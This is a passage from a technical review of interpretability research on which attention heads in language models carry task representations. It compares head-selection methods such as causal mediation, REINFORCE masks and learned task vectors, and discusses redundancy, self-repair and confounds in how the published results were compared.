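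| Visual task vectors | Mean activations for each token | 0 or 1 | Replacement | Left to the search, out of 512 | 100 one-example prompts, 10 images | REINFORCE on the task's loss |
| MTV | Mean activations | 0 or 1 | Replacement | Left to the search | 400 examples for the means, 100 for the heads | REINFORCE on the answer's first token |
| LTV | Weighted sum of means in each layer | Any real number | Added at every layer | All (448 in GPT-J) | 10,000 samples | Gradient descent |
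| SITE | Mean activations | 0 to 1 | Blend of old output and mean | All (1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B), half with weights above 0.5 | 50 ten-example prompts, up to 400 training answers | Gradient descent |
| STV | Cluster centres | 0 or 1 | Replacement | 64 or 300 | 100 four-example prompts, plus answers for the search | REINFORCE, for the values only |

All six methods rely on known answers. Function vectors need no training, but AIE still ranks heads by the probability of the correct answer. STV's sensitivity score is the only head-selection rule that doesn't use the answer to the query. The table overstates what SITE needs, since Park and colleagues report that 30 to 50 labelled examples are generally enough.

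### Why single scores and joint search disagree

Take three heads, A, B and C, with invented effects. Inserting a head's mean activation, alone or with others, raises the correct answer's probability by these amounts:

| Means inserted | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.56 |

Heads A and B are redundant. Perhaps both identify the task as antonyms, so the second adds almost nothing. C might supply the answer format, which is of little use until the model has identified the task. Picking the two heads with the largest individual effects gives A and B, for a total of 0.31, while a search over pairs gives A and C, for 0.55.

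The ranking of the heads depends on how one measures their effects:

| Head | Inserted alone | Averaged over all settings of the other two | Removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| B | +0.29 | +0.19 | −0.01 |
| C | +0.10 | +0.21 | −0.25 |

AIE corresponds to the first column. REINFORCE follows the middle column at the start of a search, when every switch is on half the time. It therefore raises C's probability fastest, even though C has the lowest individual score.

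Once A and C are usually on, B changes accuracy by only 0.01, so a noisy search might leave it on or off. A run that happened to favour B early could instead settle on B and C, with an accuracy of 0.54. Two runs could therefore return different heads with nearly the same accuracy. This could explain the inconsistent head sets that Ma and colleagues observed in MTV, even if the search worked well.

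Building the set one head at a time, testing each remaining head together with those already chosen, handles redundancy with less computation. In the example, this finds A and then C. Picking ten heads out of 1,024 this way takes 10,195 tests per prompt, about ten times as many as scoring every head alone. It can still miss a pair in which neither head has any effect by itself, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case.

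Joint searches also miss good sets. When Hojel and colleagues restricted their segmentation searches to the image model's encoder, REINFORCE averaged an mIoU of 0.125 over the four splits, while the greedy search averaged 0.188. The greedy search covered at most 17 of the encoder's 24 layers, so REINFORCE could have selected every position the greedy search used, as well as others. In the decoder, REINFORCE did better, scoring 0.310 against 0.260 for the greedy search. A head may therefore be missing from a mask because of the search method, even if it is useful for the task.

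### Heads that compensate for one another

The last column of the table above measures the effect of disabling a head. Disabling A or B alone appears to have almost no effect, because the other compensates. Tests of sufficiency and necessity can therefore give different results for redundant heads.

In real models, the remaining components can also change their behaviour when one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found a similar effect for individual heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

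Part of the explanation is that a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it to compute the output. Removing one head's contribution can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. Inserting a large vector has the opposite effect, making every other contribution relatively smaller. A head's measured effect therefore depends partly on the size of what other heads write.

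Disabling one head at a time is a poor test of importance because other heads can compensate for the missing one, an effect called self-repair. Yin and Steinhardt partly avoided this problem by disabling up to 20% of heads at once, which leaves fewer heads to compensate.

Heads seem to substitute for one another in the task-representation work too. SITE worked well with either of two groups of layers that share no heads, and Nam and colleagues' gates rarely identified the same heads as helpful across repeated runs.

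### When a learned weight measures importance

Learned weights can be read as a ranking of heads only under conditions that the published methods mostly don't meet.

One condition is that the heads' outputs have similar sizes. In an LTV, a head contributes its weight times its mean activation. A head with a weight of 0.2 and a mean of length 10 adds a vector of length 2, while a head with a weight of 3 and a mean of length 0.5 adds one of length 1.5. The first head contributes more, although its weight is 15 times smaller. In SITE, a head's output changes by the weight times the distance between the mean and that output, so even a weight of 0.95 has almost no effect if the two are already close.

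Multiplying each weight by the length of the head's mean corrects for scale, but some heads write large vectors whatever the context. To remove this background, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average a head's attention over a large body of text, use the average to predict what the head would normally write, and subtract the prediction from what it does write. The remainder reflects unusual attention and values that context has altered. With a single forward pass, choosing function-vector heads by the size of this remainder and inserting the remainders gave accuracy comparable to that of causal mediation. But when Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the remainder over general text, the list included heads that track position or content as well as known in-context learning heads,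 so a large remainder shows that a head responds to context but not that it helps with a task.

Negative weights are also easy to misread. Suppose the first number in each vector encodes the task and the second encodes something irrelevant, such as punctuation. Head 1 has a mean of (3, 4) and head 2 has a mean of (0, 4). Weights of 1 and −1 give (3, 0), which keeps the task component and cancels the irrelevant one. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although head 2 contains no task information. In regression, statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

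The weights may not even be unique. Let two heads have nearly parallel means, (1, 0) and (1, 0.05):

| Weight on head 1 | Weight on head 2 | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0.05) |
| 3 | −1 | (2, −0.05) |
| −1 | 3 | (2, 0.15) |

The three vectors differ by at most a tenth of their length, so they will probably have similar effects on the model. But the second row suggests that head 1 helps and head 2 hurts, and the third row suggests the opposite.

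Training usually won't separate the weights of two heads whose means are nearly parallel. The gradient for each weight is the dot product of that head's mean with the gradient at the point of insertion, $g \cdot \bar{a}_j$, so the two weights get nearly equal gradients. Both move by about the same amount at each step, and the difference between them stays close to its initial value. An LTV's weights are initialized randomly, so that difference would be mostly chance.

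Exact duplicates are unlikely, since a layer of GPT-J has only 16 mean activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But the loss may not respond to every direction in that space. If it responded to only three, the layer's 16 weights could shift in 13 independent directions without changing the loss.

Weights can also trade off across layers. A vector added after layer 5 remains in the residual stream after layer 6. If heads in the two layers write similar vectors, training can lower a weight in one layer and raise one in the other with little effect on the answer.

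Saglam and colleagues suggest that LTV weights "naturally converge to their optimal values" with enough data, because the regression error stops improving as the training prompts get longer. A flat error shows that the predictions have settled. Showing that the weights have settled too would require training from several random starts and checking that each head gets the same weight every time.

A better measure is how far accuracy falls when a head is removed from the finished representation, both before and after the rest is retrained. In the three-head example, dropping A from the pair A and C cuts the gain from 0.55 to 0.10. If the search can then choose a replacement, it picks B and the gain returns to 0.54. So this representation uses A but doesn't need it. A head's weight or inclusion in a mask doesn't show whether the representation needs the head or only uses it.

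### Confounds in comparisons with function vectors

Nearly every paper on a newer method compares it with function vectors and reports a large gain. The authors usually credit the better choice or weighting of heads, but several other things change at the same time:

| Newer method | Model | Function-vector baseline | What the newer method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual task vectors | Llama 2 7B | One head set for all tasks, added at layer 11 | Chooses heads per task, replaces outputs in place |
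| MTV | Qwen-VL | Added at layer 20, with no layer search | Chooses heads per task, replaces outputs in place, trains on 100 answers |
| LTV | GPT-J | One head set for all tasks, unweighted | Uses all heads, inserts at every layer, trains weights on 10,000 samples |
| SITE | Llama-3.1-8B | Settings taken from Llama 2 7B | Uses all heads, blends outputs in place, trains on up to 400 answers |

In every row, the place of insertion and the amount of task-specific fitting change along with the choice of heads. Pham and colleagues found that inserting the means in a different place, or choosing heads separately for each task, improves results even when AIE is still used to select the heads. Some of the reported gains surely come from these changes.

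The baseline's scores differ between papers. For function vectors on Qwen-VL, Ma and colleagues list a higher score than Huang and colleagues on VizWiz but a lower one on OK-VQA (52.8% compared with 59.0%), so neither implementation is better on both benchmarks.

Scoring rules differ as well. For antonyms with no examples in the prompt, Todd and colleagues report 48.2% with GPT-J and Saglam and colleagues report 35.2%. Todd and colleagues leave out queries that the model gets wrong with ten examples, while Saglam and colleagues count every query. Because of such differences, it isn't safe to copy a function-vector score from one paper into another paper's table.

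Hojel and colleagues' test on their image model comes closest to isolating head choice, because causal mediation and REINFORCE both replace outputs in place. But the causal-mediation baseline replaced a fixed 25% of activations, while the number replaced with REINFORCE could vary.

A controlled test would start from one reference condition and change one thing at a time. Take one model and one set of mean activations. For each task, pick the 20 heads with the highest AIE on that task and replace their outputs in place. Then run these comparisons on the same held-out queries:

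| Change to the reference condition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Add the sum of the same 20 means at the best single layer | Insertion method |
| Use the 20 heads with the highest AIE averaged over all tasks | Sharing heads between tasks |
| Use 20 heads chosen jointly, from the same labelled answers | Joint selection |
| Keep the same 20 heads but train their weights | Trained weights |
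| Use more heads, still ranked by AIE | Number of heads |

An additional condition, training weights on 20 *random* heads, would help to interpret the others. If these weights performed almost as well as weights trained on the AIE heads, most of the gain would come from labelled training and very little from the choice of heads.

The test needs many random sets because scores vary so much from one draw to the next. On segmentation, Hojel and colleagues' random positions scored between 0.08 and 0.25 across the four splits. On the second split, they equalled causal mediation on segmentation at 0.25 and beat it on in-painting, with an error of 1.2 compared with 1.8. The other methods varied far less between splits, so the random draws probably caused most of this spread.

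### Location or adapter?

A learned mask may locate a task representation that the model already forms when it reads examples, in which case the chosen heads are evidence of how the model represents the task. Or the mask may be a very small adapter, a set of trained numbers that makes the model do the task, possibly through a different mechanism from the one it uses when it reads examples.

Park and colleagues lean towards the first reading. They describe SITE as optimizing only the places where means go in, and they put the LTV in a separate group of methods that optimize the inserted content. The distinction is thinner than it sounds. Under SITE, the attention output of one layer at the last token becomes

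$$\sum_{j} (1-\alpha_j)\,a_j(p) \;+\; \sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\bar{a}_j$$

where both terms are taken after the output projection. The second sum is the same for every query, so it works as a trained bias. The first sum turns each head's own output down by a trained amount. Biases and rescaling are both standard ingredients of small fine-tuning methods. The second sum also has exactly the form of an LTV's layer vector, with weights restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

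A mask can also store the identity of a task. Specifying one of the 57 tasks in Park and colleagues' main benchmark takes six bits, and a mask over 1,024 heads can hold up to 1,024 bits. SITE's high accuracy with random vectors confirms that masks can do this in practice.

Swapping masks between tasks gives evidence for both readings. Accuracy collapses when the adjective and verb tasks swap masks, which suggests that the mask determines the task. But Park and colleagues' results for Mixtral-8x7B, a larger language model, include cases that suggest otherwise. English–French translation scored 82.2% with its own mask and 80.6% with a mask trained to *capitalize words*. Giving a word's first letter as a capital scored 99.4% with the translation mask. A mask trained only on translation has no obvious way to specify first letters, so the means must have supplied the task.

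These masks are among the three best of 57 for each task, so they don't show how masks usually perform. On the first-letter task, the masks for classifying news and for naming a landmark's country scored 0.0%. Still, the location reading seems right for some pairs of tasks and the adapter reading for others.

The published scores for the swaps count only answers that are correct for the task the means came from. It would be easy to score the same outputs against the mask's task too, which would show directly which of the two tasks the model was performing. Hendel and colleagues did something similar when they put a vector for one task into a prompt showing another.

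A more demanding test would train a mask for one task using mean activations from another, such as training it to make the model produce antonyms using activations from translation prompts. If masks only locate an existing representation, this should mostly fail, because translation prompts don't demonstrate antonyms. If it worked about as well as random vectors do, the training would be building the task behaviour from whatever vectors it had. The random-vector experiment also needs repeating for MTV, STV and the LTV, because their trained parts could carry task information too. The LTV's unbounded weights give it even more freedom than SITE has.

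Neither test shows whether the model uses the chosen heads when it learns from examples. Testing that requires disabling them in ordinary ten-example prompts, as Yin and Steinhardt did for FV heads. SITE's masks are hard to test this way, because disabling 500 heads would damage almost any ability. A fair test would disable a small group of the highest-weighted heads, then compare the damage with that from disabling equally large groups of low-weighted heads whose outputs have similar magnitude.

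## Do different selection criteria pick the same heads?

A few studies have counted the heads that two selection methods share, and the overlap is usually above chance but far from complete. If both methods found the heads that a model uses to represent a task, they should pick mostly the same ones. Fairly different sets of heads also sometimes work equally well.

### Ten heads chosen in two ways

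Adler and colleagues came closest to a controlled test in September 2026. They compared AIE with their own score, which measures how far a head departs from its typical output and doesn't use the answer to the query. Every task prompt here ends in a colon, so the typical output $\hat{a}_{\ell j}$ is an estimate of what the head writes at a colon in ordinary text:

$$r_{\ell j} = \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat{a}_{\ell j}$$

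The score is the length of this deviation. Suppose one head has a mean output of (5, 1) on the task and a typical output of (5, 0), while another has a mean output of (1, 2) on the task and a typical output of (0, 0). The first head has the longer mean output, but the second ranks higher because its deviation is (1, 2), compared with (0, 1) for the first.

The experiment crosses two ways of choosing ten heads with two ways of building a vector from them. The vector is either the sum of the heads' mean outputs, as in a function vector, or the sum of their deviations. Every vector is injected into the same layer at the same strength. The AIE heads are selected separately for each task, which removes another confound in earlier comparisons with function vectors. The table shows percent accuracy for Gemma 2 2B with no examples in the prompt, over 120 test queries per task.

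| Task | Heads shared | AIE heads, means | AIE heads, deviations | Deviation heads, means | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Country → capital | 2–3 | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Present → past | 3 | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country → language | 2 | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country → currency | 2–3 | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English → French | 2 | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

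The heads selected by the two scores are mostly different. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so two random sets of ten would share 0.5 heads on average, and three or more only about 1% of the time. The AIE heads are in layers 12 to 15 of 26, and the same head ranks first on all six tasks. The deviation heads are in layers 6 to 9 and vary more from task to task.

Neither set of heads is better overall. The deviation heads fail almost completely on capitals and currencies but do better than the AIE heads on French translation. Inserting deviations instead of means raises accuracy by 20 points on average with the AIE heads but lowers it by about 4 points with the deviation heads.

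Adler and colleagues repeated the test with each head's vector added at that head's own layer. This raised accuracy by 13 points on average, in line with what Pham and colleagues found, and helped both sets of heads about equally. These are the results when the inserted values are deviations:

| Task | AIE heads | Deviation heads |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 86 | 79 |
| Country → capital | 88 | 19 |
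| Present → past | 89 | 97 |
| Country → language | 32 | 60 |
| Country → currency | 76 | 0 |
| English → French | 24 | 71 |

The AIE heads average 66% and the deviation heads 54%, but choosing the better set for each task would raise the average to 80%. Each score evidently misses useful heads that the other selects. Inserting both sets together would show whether they supply different information.

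Some of the disagreement may be noise. The AIE estimates here use only ten corrupted prompts per task. On antonyms, the model already gave the right answer a probability of 0.35 on those prompts, which left less room for any head to raise it.

The evidence for subtracting the typical output is also weaker than it looks. As a control, Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the length of their mean outputs without subtracting anything, and accuracy on capitals fell to zero. But accuracy on capitals is also low with their own score, at 1% with a summed vector and about 20% with separate insertion.

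The results differ for GPT-J. That comparison uses the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published, and each head's typical output is its average over 241 colons from web text.

| Task | Heads shared | Published heads, means | Published heads, deviations | Deviation heads, means | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 7 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Country → capital | 5 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
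| Present → past | 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |

The differences within each task are too small to be meaningful. Random sets of ten heads scored 0% to 1%, so the choice of heads matters, but more than one set works.

The paper describes the GPT-J sets as coinciding more closely than the Gemma sets in its main text, but as largely different in its appendix. When Adler and colleagues reran AIE on GPT-J for each of the three tasks, they recovered seven, eight and seven of the ten published heads. For antonyms, then, the deviation score agrees with the published list as well as a rerun of AIE does. For past tenses the agreement is clearly weaker, but the accuracy is still about the same. The four shared heads might explain the similar accuracy, and a test without them would settle whether they do.

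Both scores also measure heads only at the last token, so they can miss heads that act earlier in the prompt. An induction head, for instance, relies on heads in earlier layers that mark each token with the one before it. In a ranking of GPT-2's heads by deviation over general text, three induction heads are in the top 20 of 144, while the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom. Adler and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads apply the same rule everywhere, so their output is never unusual. The model may therefore still need a head that scores low.

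### Heads that represent a concept but don't trigger the task

An antonym task can appear as a list of word pairs, as the same list in French, or as a multiple-choice quiz. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (February 2026) looks for heads whose outputs reflect the concept regardless of format. It tests two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on seven concepts, such as antonyms and cause-and-effect, with 50 prompts per concept in each of three formats.

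The researchers select heads using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they make a table of the cosine similarities between its outputs on every pair of the 1,050 prompts. A second table has a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. A head scores highly if its outputs are similar for an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt, but not for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. Summing the outputs of the top heads gives a *concept vector*.

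This table shows how many heads are in the top group by both concept score and AIE. The last column gives the number expected if the two top-100 lists were unrelated.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

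*Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes that the two sets are largely distinct, which is true of the highest-ranked heads. But the top-100 lists share three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the scores are clearly related. Yin and Steinhardt similarly found that function-vector and induction scores are correlated, although the top-ranked heads overlap little.

The two kinds of vector behave differently when the prompt format changes. Function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This is consistent with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors worked across 20 prompt layouts, because those were all open-ended questions.

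To test steering, the researchers gave the models prompts that mix examples of one concept with examples of English–French translation. The models tend to translate, but the added vector should make them follow the other concept. In one such prompt, the input to Llama 3.1 70B was "salty". Without a vector, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word *salé* and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows the token whose probability each antonym vector raised most, in percentage points.

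| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector encodes the format as well as the concept, so it makes the model produce a French antonym or the punctuation that starts a multiple-choice answer, while the concept vector leaves out the format. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms when the surrounding examples were Spanish.

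However, concept vectors have almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples. They can strengthen a concept that the prompt already shows, but most methods for building task representations aim to make the model perform a task without examples. The variance-ratio score that Hojel and colleagues tried in their image model had a similar weakness.

The researchers tested whether AIE missed the concept heads only because it normally patches between prompts in the same format. They took activations from one format and inserted them into another. In each of the six combinations, one to four of the five highest-scoring heads were standard function-vector heads, and none were concept heads. The overlap with the function-vector heads was lowest when patching into multiple-choice prompts, but the largest effect of any head there was only 0.01 or 0.02, so those rankings mean little.

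Prompt format still affects which heads AIE selects. In Llama 3.1 70B, only three heads are in the top ten for all three formats, and six are in the top ten only for multiple choice. A published list of function-vector heads therefore depends partly on how the experimenters wrote their prompts.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* offers two explanations for the concept heads. They might detect the concept while function-vector heads carry it out, or they might be a backup that the model rarely uses. The evidence so far comes only from patching. Disabling the concept heads during ordinary in-context learning would help distinguish the two explanations.

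### Recognizing the task and learning the mapping

A model that labels film reviews from examples has to identify "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers, and then choose between them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads behind these two abilities, which they call task recognition and task learning.

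Their scores need no patching. A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its last hidden state with that word's output vector. Write $u_y$ for the output vector of label $y$, and $P$ for projection onto the space that the labels' output vectors span. For a head output $a$ and correct label $y^*$,

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

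As an invented example, suppose the label "positive" has the output vector (1, 0, 0) and "negative" has (0, 1, 0). On a positive review, one head writes (3, 3, 0) and another writes (1, 0, 4). The first head has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. The second has a recognition score of 1 and a learning score of 1, because it promotes only the correct label.

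Yang and colleagues tested six models on seven classification datasets and selected the top 3% of heads by each score. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the query. Disabling the recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

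The term "task recognition" slightly overstates what the heads do. The score selects heads that promote particular words and their near-synonyms. Disabling these heads had little effect when the experimenters replaced the labels with digits, so the model presumably uses other heads to recognize that the answers are 0 and 1.

Which heads steer the model better depends on the kind of task. In classification, adding the summed outputs of recognition heads to prompts without examples raised accuracy to about the level of in-context learning, while learning heads helped less. When the model wrote short film reviews with a requested sentiment, a language-model judge gave higher ratings to the reviews steered with learning heads. Learning heads also did better on book reviews with a wider range of sentiments.

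For two Qwen models, however, both kinds of head worked about equally well on classification. Yang and colleagues point out that these models score above 20% without examples, considerably higher than the others. A vector that supplies the labels would plausibly add less to a model that can already tell which labels to use, but they didn't test this separately.

The writing results are harder to interpret. Free text has no fixed labels, so heads for the film reviews were scored using the words "positive" and "negative". The vector then appears to average prompts asking for positive and negative reviews. If so, it can't specify which sentiment to produce. The higher ratings may come from better review style rather than a learned mapping. The method also doesn't reliably help, since in Yi-34B every vector lowered the ratings below the unmodified model's.

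Adler and colleagues found a clear case of recognition without learning in GPT-2 small. When they added the deviation vector for capitals, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost always the wrong one. The vector promoted capitals in general, including some that appeared nowhere in the experiment.

Yang and colleagues compared recognition and learning heads with induction heads, but did not measure how many of either are also function-vector heads. The top 10% of induction heads rank on average in the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning, where random heads would also rank. Yang and colleagues connect this result to Yin and Steinhardt, whom they cite for a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found very little overlap.

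The two studies also define induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt used repeated random tokens, while Yang and colleagues measured how much a head attends to the labels in a real prompt. Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads attend mainly to the example answers, so many of them would probably count as induction heads by the second definition.

### Heads found by training

Nam and colleagues compared AIE with their causal head gating, which trains a gate between 0 and 1 for every head. They tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on six tasks from the function-vector work and counted a head as an AIE head if its AIE was more than three standard deviations above the mean. They fitted the gates ten times per task and kept each head's highest helpfulness score. The AIE heads had much higher helpfulness scores than the rest ($p < 10^{-8}$).

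The agreement is real but one-way. AIE heads tend to belong to some set of heads that can do the task, but so do many other heads. Taking the best of ten runs is a lenient measure, since most heads counted as helpful in at least one run on the paper's other questions. The paper doesn't report how many heads are shared.

A variant of the method separates heads by how the prompt presents the task. Nam and colleagues trained gates on five of six tasks to destroy the model's ability to learn from ten examples while preserving its ability to follow a written instruction, then tested the gates on the remaining task. Accuracy from examples fell to zero. Accuracy from instructions held up well for three of the six tasks, but for plurals it fell from 98% to 21%. Some heads therefore seem to support learning from examples across tasks without being essential when the model gets an instruction, although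 some tasks need the same heads either way.

No published study seems to have counted how many function-vector heads appear in a REINFORCE or SITE mask. A SITE mask would include about ten of any 20 heads by chance, so a count for SITE would have to allow for the mask's size. The LTV's weights show no visible pattern and don't define a set of heads to compare.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* identifies another group, called key heads, which respond to an inserted vector. The researchers train a vector directly, insert it at a middle layer, and score each later head by the size of its output multiplied by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. Disabling the top 10% hurt accuracy far more than disabling random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the key heads cluster just after the insertion layer and again in the final layers. A low overlap with function-vector heads would not be evidence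 against AIE, because function-vector heads supply task information and key heads use it. Moving the vector to a different layer would also change the list of key heads, because only heads after the insertion layer can qualify.

### Layers, tasks and numbers of heads

The studies agree fairly well about depth:

| Score | Where the top heads are | Same heads across tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| AIE, GPT-J | Nine of ten in layers 8–15 of 28 | Mostly |
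| AIE, Gemma 2 2B | Layers 12–15 of 26 | Mostly |
| Deviation, Gemma 2 2B | Layers 6–9 of 26 | Less so |
| Concept similarity, four models | Similar layers to AIE heads | One set for all concepts, by design |
| Task recognition, six models | Deeper than learning heads | Mostly |
| Task learning, six models | Earlier than recognition heads | No |

Methods that insert head outputs mostly select heads from about a quarter to just over halfway through the network. SITE's poor results in the last third of the layers fit this pattern.

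Recognition heads sit deeper, probably because the recognition score measures what a head contributes directly to the label words. Early heads affect the answer mostly through later layers. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* supports this explanation. Its vectors trained for early layers correspond to unrelated words when passed directly through the output layer, and only later layers turn them towards the task's labels. The recognition score would miss a useful head that wrote such a vector.

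Whether tasks share heads depends on what the score measures. Heads that signal the kind of answer recur across tasks. In the Llama models, disabling the recognition heads found on one film-review dataset also brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets about logical inference. Heads that pick out the correct answer vary much more from task to task. SITE's masks show both patterns. They transfer between translation tasks but fail badly between opposite word-picking tasks.

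Wang found that heads that suppress the correct answer on one task can support it on another. Averaging over tasks, as the usual AIE does, could give such a head a score near zero.

Estimates of how many heads matter vary widely. Todd and colleagues built function vectors from about 2% of heads. Yang and colleagues ranked heads by recognition score and found that accuracy kept rising until they had included about the top 7%. Nam and colleagues classed 53% of heads as helpful on mathematics questions, about twice the share on syntax. These figures measure different things. A few heads can be enough to specify a task, but performing it may take many more.
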